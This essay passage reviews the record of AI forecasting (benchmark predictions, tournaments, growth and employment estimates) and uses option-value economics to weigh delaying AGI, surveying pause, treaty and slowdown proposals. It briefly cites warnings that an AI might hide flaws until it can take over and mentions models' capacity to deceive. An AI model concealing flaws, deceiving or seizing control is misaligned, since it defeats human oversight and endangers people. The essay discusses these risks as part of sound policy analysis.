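People who grade their own forecasts can be lenient, though this group published its misses and its method. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, has graded 69 of its own forecasts and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, but how good that record is depends on how hard the predictions were. *AI 2027* made difficult predictions and did well on them, and its errors were mostly in expecting progress too soon. However, its most important claim, that automated research would lead to superintelligence within months, can't be graded yet because the predicted dates haven't arrived.

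### Particular abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli, Danny Hernandez, Liane Lovitt and colleagues argued that the overall performance of language models is easier to predict than their specific skills. As developers trained larger models on more data, the average error at predicting text fell along a smooth curve, so they could estimate the next model's error before paying to train it. Specific skills, however, could appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 per cent of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was correct 8 per cent of the time, and the one with 175 billion was correct 80 per cent of the time.

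Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo later argued, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), that much of this abruptness came from how researchers scored the models. If a problem has ten steps and the answer counts only when all of them are right, a model that gets each step right half the time solves one problem in a thousand. At 80 per cent per step it solves 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent it solves 60 per cent. Steady improvement on single steps would therefore look like a sudden jump to a researcher who scored only whole answers.

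In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto used results from about a hundred public models to show that the scores of weaker models could predict several such jumps. So Ganguli and colleagues' contrast is less sharp than it first seemed. But the method works only for skills that are already tested, and only while models keep improving in the same way. Even a predicted jump is still real for a user, who needs the whole answer.

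#### What forecasters expected

Forecasters have usually underestimated AI's abilities. In 2021 they predicted that the best model would score 12.7 per cent on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20 per cent extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Google's model Minerva scored about 50 per cent that month.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, was a larger test with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests. When the Forecasting Research Institute wrote *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

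| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four mistakes could follow from underestimating how fast language models would improve, so they should not be counted separately. The participants greatly overestimated progress in making hydrogen with renewable electricity and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual amount was about 10,000 tonnes.

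Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group's members individually beat a rule that just extended the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but there was no good evidence that even this beat the trend. (The rule had an advantage, since many questions were about things that change slowly or rarely happen.)

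Later panels have also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2025 the median expert in Murphy and colleagues' panel expected AI to score 75 per cent by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student days. The best model solved about 5 per cent of the harder fourth tier when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version of that tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

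The same panel gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and people had solved only one. The chance for 2030 was 20 per cent, according to Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. AI reached this milestone in November 2026, about a year after the panel's forecasts came out. An event with a 20 per cent chance happens one time in five, so this alone doesn't prove the panel wrong, but it fits the pattern. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 61 people had forecast the next solution for September 2031, as the page for isinlor's *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* (2020) showed in late 2025.

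#### A year in which forecasters did well

Forecasters did much better when they looked only one year ahead. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers, made predictions for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
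|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
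| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly good, though some participants answered after seeing OpenAI's o3 results, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 per cent while the survey was open. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

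Both forecasts about the wider world were badly wrong in opposite directions. The survey gave an outdated revenue figure, which explains part of the revenue error, but a forecaster who started from the right figure and expected revenue to triple would still have predicted only $19 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third, made the same mistake. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue, the reverse of what people usually expect of AI forecasters.

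### Effects on society

A professional forecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* compared AI to a battery that charges up with capabilities and discharges them more slowly. This view is similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion. If it is right, forecasting AI's effects requires forecasting both what AI will be able to do and what people will do with it.

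#### Small gains or explosive growth

Economists' estimates of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of several hundred. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most about 0.66 per cent over ten years. He assumed that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks, that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of those within a decade, and that this would cut the cost of doing them by about 14.4 per cent:

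0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) examined the case for growth above 30 per cent a year, at which world output would double in under three years. Murphy and colleagues quote Dario Amodei calling 20 per cent annual growth in the developing world a "dream scenario".

Most of this gap comes from differences in how much work AI does in each model. Suppose an economy needs every task in fixed proportions. If machines do a share *f* of the tasks for free, and the people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks, output rises to 1/(1 − *f*) times its old level. Output rises by about 5 per cent if *f* is 4.6 per cent, as in Acemoglu's calculation. It doubles if *f* is a half, and rises a hundredfold if *f* is 99 per cent. Once machines do everything, the number of people no longer limits output, and growth depends on how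 quickly machines and factories can build more machines and factories.

The last few tasks therefore matter more than all the earlier ones together. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made the related point in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) that an economy may be held back by work that is essential but hard to improve, however good it becomes at everything else. Acemoglu's estimate could be accurate for the AI he described but useless for AGI. If people still have to do a few of the tasks over the next ten years, models that predict explosive growth could give bad forecasts for that period even if they are right about AGI.

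Economists seem to disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not how soon it will arrive. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the differences between experts' forecasts to this disagreement. Even a perfect forecast of AI's capabilities would therefore leave most of the dispute unresolved. The experts did agree on some policies, strongly favouring targeted measures such as retraining. The public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income.

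AI companies' revenue has tracked capability closely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that it has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8-fold in 2025. Five more years at that rate would bring it to $77 trillion, about two thirds of everything the world produced in 2025. Growth must therefore slow unless the world economy becomes far larger, and forecasters can't determine from the revenue trend which will happen.

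#### Jobs

Economists don't even have an agreed prediction about employment to test. Murphy and colleagues note that in standard models, rapid technological change has an ambiguous effect on jobs in the short run and none in the long run, partly because automating some tasks makes others more valuable.

Studies from 2026 have not settled whether AI has reduced young people's employment. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that French employers have cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but that total employment has not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had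 substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

These findings are compatible, because a firm that stops recruiting juniors and keeps everyone else will employ fewer young people for years before its total headcount changes much. The Canadian result is a reason for caution about attributing the decline in young people's employment to AI, since something else, such as the rise in interest rates that began in 2022, could have reduced hiring of young people in all kinds of jobs. If researchers with payroll data still disagree about how AI has affected employment, a forecaster who predicted the effect correctly four years ago could hardly prove that the forecast was right.

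### How much better a forecaster could be

Perhaps people have not been very good at forecasting, and a better forecaster could have foreseen most of this. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, is about 70 per cent confident that AI will become far better at forecasting than the best people, instead of levelling off slightly above them.

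Alexander was responding to Daniel Reeves, who had helped to show in 2010 that prediction markets, where people bet on events, were only 3 to 6 per cent more accurate than simple statistics at forecasting film revenues and American football. Reeves took this as a sign that most of the remaining uncertainty could not be reduced. Alexander replied that sport is a misleading case because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, since nobody would watch a contest with a foregone conclusion.

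World politics has turned out to be more predictable than sport. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25, and perfect forecasts score 0. In Alexander's figures, the markets improved on 0.25 by only 0.04 in sport, while Metaculus's professional forecasters improved on it by 0.13, about half the possible improvement, on questions mostly about geopolitics.

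Alexander estimates how much better anyone could get at forecasting by comparing the possible gain with past improvements. He imagines a market that gives a 50 per cent chance to an event that will in fact happen, and works out how confident the best possible AI would be on average.

| If the best AI improved on the best people by as much as... | Its average forecast |
|---|---|
| prediction markets improved on simple statistics | 54% |
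| Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, improved on ordinary professionals | 56% |
| three times Samotsvety's improvement, a figure he derives from computer chess | 62% |

Alexander admits that the arithmetic is rough and that he relied on AI for some of it. The gains are worth having, but a forecaster who says 62 per cent is still mostly guessing. Alexander's estimates also average over many kinds of question. He thinks a question such as whether AI will take most jobs by 2050 might have almost no irreducible uncertainty, because a genius who fully understood AI and economics could work out the answer. That seems optimistic, because the answer also depends on laws nobody has proposed yet and discoveries nobody has made, and chaos limits what even a perfect model of society could predict.

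In a 2025 podcast, the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to match the best human forecasters in 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen expected it in 1 to 2, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* Cowen's estimate looks closer, whether or not AI has already caught up, as it may have. In July 2026 the institute found several AI systems statistically level with superforecasters on its own benchmark. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* cautions that the superforecasters' predictions were last collected in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. In live contests on Metaculus, professionals were still beating individual AI systems as of May, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026).

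If AI forecasters improve along with the systems they forecast, human foresight might not fall behind as quickly as Vinge expected. People would then have to trust forecasts whose reasoning they might not understand, from systems that might benefit from a particular answer.

### From a record before AGI to foresight after it

Suppose forecasters had predicted every benchmark score and employment figure correctly up to the day before AGI. Their record would show that their methods work during rapid change and that they know how confident to be, but not that the methods would still work after AGI. Someone who thinks forecasting will still work after AGI and someone who thinks it will fail can both expect the same perfect record beforehand, so the record isn't evidence for either view over the other.

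In data from a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risks. The most accurate forecasters were neither systematically more nor systematically less worried about AI than the least accurate. Asking only the forecasters with the best records therefore won't settle the argument about catastrophe, because their answers cover the same range as everyone else's.

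The Forecasting Research Institute also asked 22 people to look for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds about the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. One group put that chance at 20 per cent and the other at 0.12 per cent. The answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. They disagreed mostly about what happens later, which nothing before 2030 could test.

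A forecasting record is more useful if AI takes over research gradually, because forecasters can check whether their errors grow as AI's share rises from a tenth to half to nearly all of the work. There are hints that errors grew in 2026. In April the panel's median expert expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5. In May, before the survey had closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos. The Riemann proof came years before most forecasters expected a result of that kind, and the Epoch index reached the top of its predicted range. However, reasoning models made forecasts just as inaccurate in 2024, when people still did almost all of the research.

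## What follows for a decision when a step is irreversible and its results are uncertain

Someone has to decide whether and when to build AGI, even though forecasters can't reliably tell governments and companies what it would do to the world. Economists studied this kind of decision in the 1970s, mostly with forests in mind. In an example from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as Sunstein describes it, the authorities can keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or let loggers clear it, but they don't yet know how much either is worth. They can still log the forest later if they keep it now, but they can't get it back once it is logged. It is therefore worth giving up something to wait for better information, even if logging looks slightly better today.

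In the same year, the French economist Claude Henry examined a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. The average leaves out their chance to learn more and change their minds.

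Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The OECD calls the version in these papers "quasi-option value", meaning the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher later listed three conditions for it: costs and benefits are uncertain, time is likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one alternative is irreversible. Sunstein gives marriage as an everyday example. Where divorce is difficult, people have reason to do much more to keep their options open before the wedding.

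### A worked example

Suppose a government is deciding whether to let a company build AGI. There is an 80 per cent chance that AGI would turn out well, which is worth 100, and a 20 per cent chance that it would turn out badly, which is worth −200. Never building it is worth nothing, and waiting costs 10. The numbers are purely illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Building now has an expected value of

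0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40

If waiting reveals which case holds, the government can build only in the good case, and expects

0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70

The table adds three variations.

| What happens | Expected value |
|---|---|
| The government builds now, and the harm is irreversible | 40 |
| It waits and finds out which case holds | 70 |
| It waits, learns nothing and then builds | 30 |
| It waits while researchers halve the chance of the bad case, then builds | 60 |
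| It builds now, and people can undo most of the harm, so the bad case costs only 20 | 76 |

A planner who looked only at the average of 40 would build, which is the mistake Henry described. Waiting is better if the government learns enough from it, but loses 10 if the government learns nothing. If people could undo most of the harm, building now would be better than even a delay that revealed everything, because trying AGI and repairing any damage would lose less than waiting. So when building already looks worthwhile on average, waiting makes sense only if the harm would be irreversible and the government has a chance to learn from the delay.

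The government could learn how dangerous the system is or how to make it safer. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls these abilities "risk evaluation" and "safety progress", and adds a third, "capability restraint", which is the ability to hold AI development back when safety requires it. Delaying development to do this research requires capability restraint.

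Waiting can be worthwhile even if the information it provides is imperfect. Suppose tests during the delay would expose a share *d* of the bad cases and never raise a false alarm. Waiting is then worth 30 + 40*d*, which is more than 40 if the tests catch over a quarter of the bad cases. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that some flaws may stay hidden until an AI is able to take over. Even if half the bad cases had such flaws, a delay that exposed the other half would be worth 50.

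The case for waiting is strongest when people are ignorant now but could know more later. If the consequences of AGI were strictly unknowable, people would learn nothing by waiting and would still bear the disadvantages of the delay. Unknowability is therefore not a reason for caution, as Bostrom's objection to Vinge implied.

If the bad case is human extinction, −200 may seem far too mild. At −500, building now has an expected value of −20, so the government should refuse even if it could never learn anything more. It would then be refusing because building AGI has a negative expected value, not because waiting would bring better information. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) separates these two reasons. Under its Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should buy an option to prevent it later. Under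 its Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, they should take special precautions against the worst case.

The example also treats building AGI as a yes-or-no choice, but a government could gradually allow more powerful systems. Economists have found that the preference for waiting is less certain when people choose how much to do rather than whether to act. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, this preference holds more widely than most economists recognise, but it can fail when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

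### When delay is irreversible too

Sunstein points out that every option in a decision may risk irreversible losses. A country that burns less coal to protect the climate may build more nuclear power stations, which carry irreversible risks of their own. This is a serious problem for the strongest versions of the precautionary principle, because a rule against any step that might do irreversible harm forbids both building AGI, which might disempower humanity, and not building it, since people might die of diseases it would have cured. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, finds only the weak versions sensible, such as the rule that governments may act before they have decisive evidence of harm. An option-value calculation avoids this problem because it counts the losses on both sides, but its answer depends on how large they are.

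Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that the losses from delay are enormous and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 445*). He finds that, for people alive today, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly.

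About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. If superintelligence would have saved them all, and only people now alive count, a year's delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Safety researchers might well achieve that in the first year of a pause but not in the tenth, so on these assumptions a pause should end once their progress falls below that rate.

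The calculation changes if future generations count. They would lose everything to extinction but very little to a few decades' delay, so a much longer pause would be worthwhile. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom says that counting only existing people isn't the view he would endorse all things considered. His paper therefore answers a narrower question than its critics sometimes suppose. In *Full speed ahead*, one of those critics, the mathematician Haggstrom, calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. People his age have a lot to gain from a cure for ageing, so part of the disagreement must be about the odds of catastrophe.

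#### Rivals who don't wait

Vinge claimed that a government that bans such technology only ensures that someone else gets it first. In the worked example, suppose the government has a careless rival for whom the good and bad cases are equally likely, and that building first would stop the rival from building. If the government waits and the rival builds first, the expected value is −60, including the loss from waiting. Waiting is then better than building only if the rival's chance of building first is below about 23 per cent.

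Building AGI first might not stop rivals from building it too. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre argues that the winner of a race would have to prevent the others from continuing, and that rival powers who expected this would have strong reasons to sabotage or attack the winner. A government that rushed might risk building AGI carelessly and still face a rival's AGI a few months later.

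How long a pause would last depends on who joins it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the United States could pause alone for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between only the United States and China might last a couple of years. Vinge's objection is therefore strong against a pause by one country, but much weaker against an agreement that covers all the countries able to build AGI.

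Such an agreement might not hold. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill notes that a country might break its promise during an intelligence explosion and get far ahead before its rival found out. He thinks spies would probably notice in time, which would let each country respond to what the other did and make cooperation easier. He also expects political leaders to dislike an economy that doubles every six months, because people already in power have little reason to risk a new world order.

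#### Lessons that come only from building

Some questions about AGI may be impossible to answer without building something close to it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that pausing in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about alignment risks, he says, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. He calls the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

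If Amodei is right, researchers learn more from a delay the later it comes, and the best time to stop would be just before AI becomes dangerous. Nobody knows when that is, so a laboratory that kept going to learn as much as possible might recognize the danger only after creating it.

### What the main proposals assume

The Future of Life Institute organised the best-known call to wait, the Statement on Superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported it on 22 October, and Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) gives the full text. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. One signatory, the AI researcher Stuart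 Russell, said that this wasn't a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

The scientific condition can be met only if researchers can learn enough without building a superintelligence. If they can't, the prohibition would never end, and Bostrom's patient would never have the operation. The condition about public support doesn't depend on option value. Someone could know exactly what superintelligence would do and still think a few companies had no right to impose it on everyone else.

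Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty for such a halt, which would start before AGI could automate AI research. The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. They admit that this would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, but consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. They therefore argue mainly that building AGI is not worth the risk, though they also hope that researchers would solve the alignment problem during the halt, which might last decades.

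They also assume that inspectors could detect cheating by keeping track of advanced chips. That gets harder as chips spread and training becomes more efficient, so people may lose the option of stopping if they don't secure it in time. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, likewise wants governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". More warnings would teach people more, but waiting for them makes sense only if people can still stop afterwards.

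Others want to slow AI down without stopping it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that society may need "the option to buy time" and asks the American government to support an international effort to create one. This is close to Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, since the signatories want the means to slow down before anyone has decided to use them. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace on 12 September. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries.

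Amodei's version has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

- Outside evaluators work inside each company with access much like an employee's.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. All these plans assume that safety research can use the extra time well and that competitors will slow down too. A general slowdown also protects whoever is ahead, and Amodei himself says developers could do the safety work without giving up commercial advantage. That is a reason to check the terms of any agreement carefully, but it doesn't make the extra time less useful.

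MacAskill applies option value to laws and treaties. Because AGI could enforce commitments indefinitely, he wants major new laws and institutions to expire, perhaps after 20 years or after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation, unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson made a similar proposal to James Madison, arguing that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought them into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

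This proposal assumes that people will be wiser later and will still have the power to choose differently. It works best against honest mistakes, such as granting AI systems the wrong rights before anyone understands whether they are conscious. It would do much less to stop a government from using its temporary control of an AGI project to make itself permanent, because the government could ignore the expiry date.

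Narayanan and Kapoor, who think people can stay in control of AI, prefer resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In AI Snake Oil, they call the policies that some recommend by analogy with nuclear weapons "likely disastrous". In the worked example's terms, they think the loss in the bad case is much smaller than 200 and the loss from restrictions is much larger than 10. Resilience would reduce the loss in the bad case further. If that loss were below 50, building now would be better than a delay that revealed everything.

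Their approach suits harms that people can survive and learn from, such as cyberattacks on hospitals, and most of the work would be worth doing even during a pause. But the approach depends on people still being able to repair the damage. For example, backups can restore a hospital's records after an attack only if its staff still control the computers.
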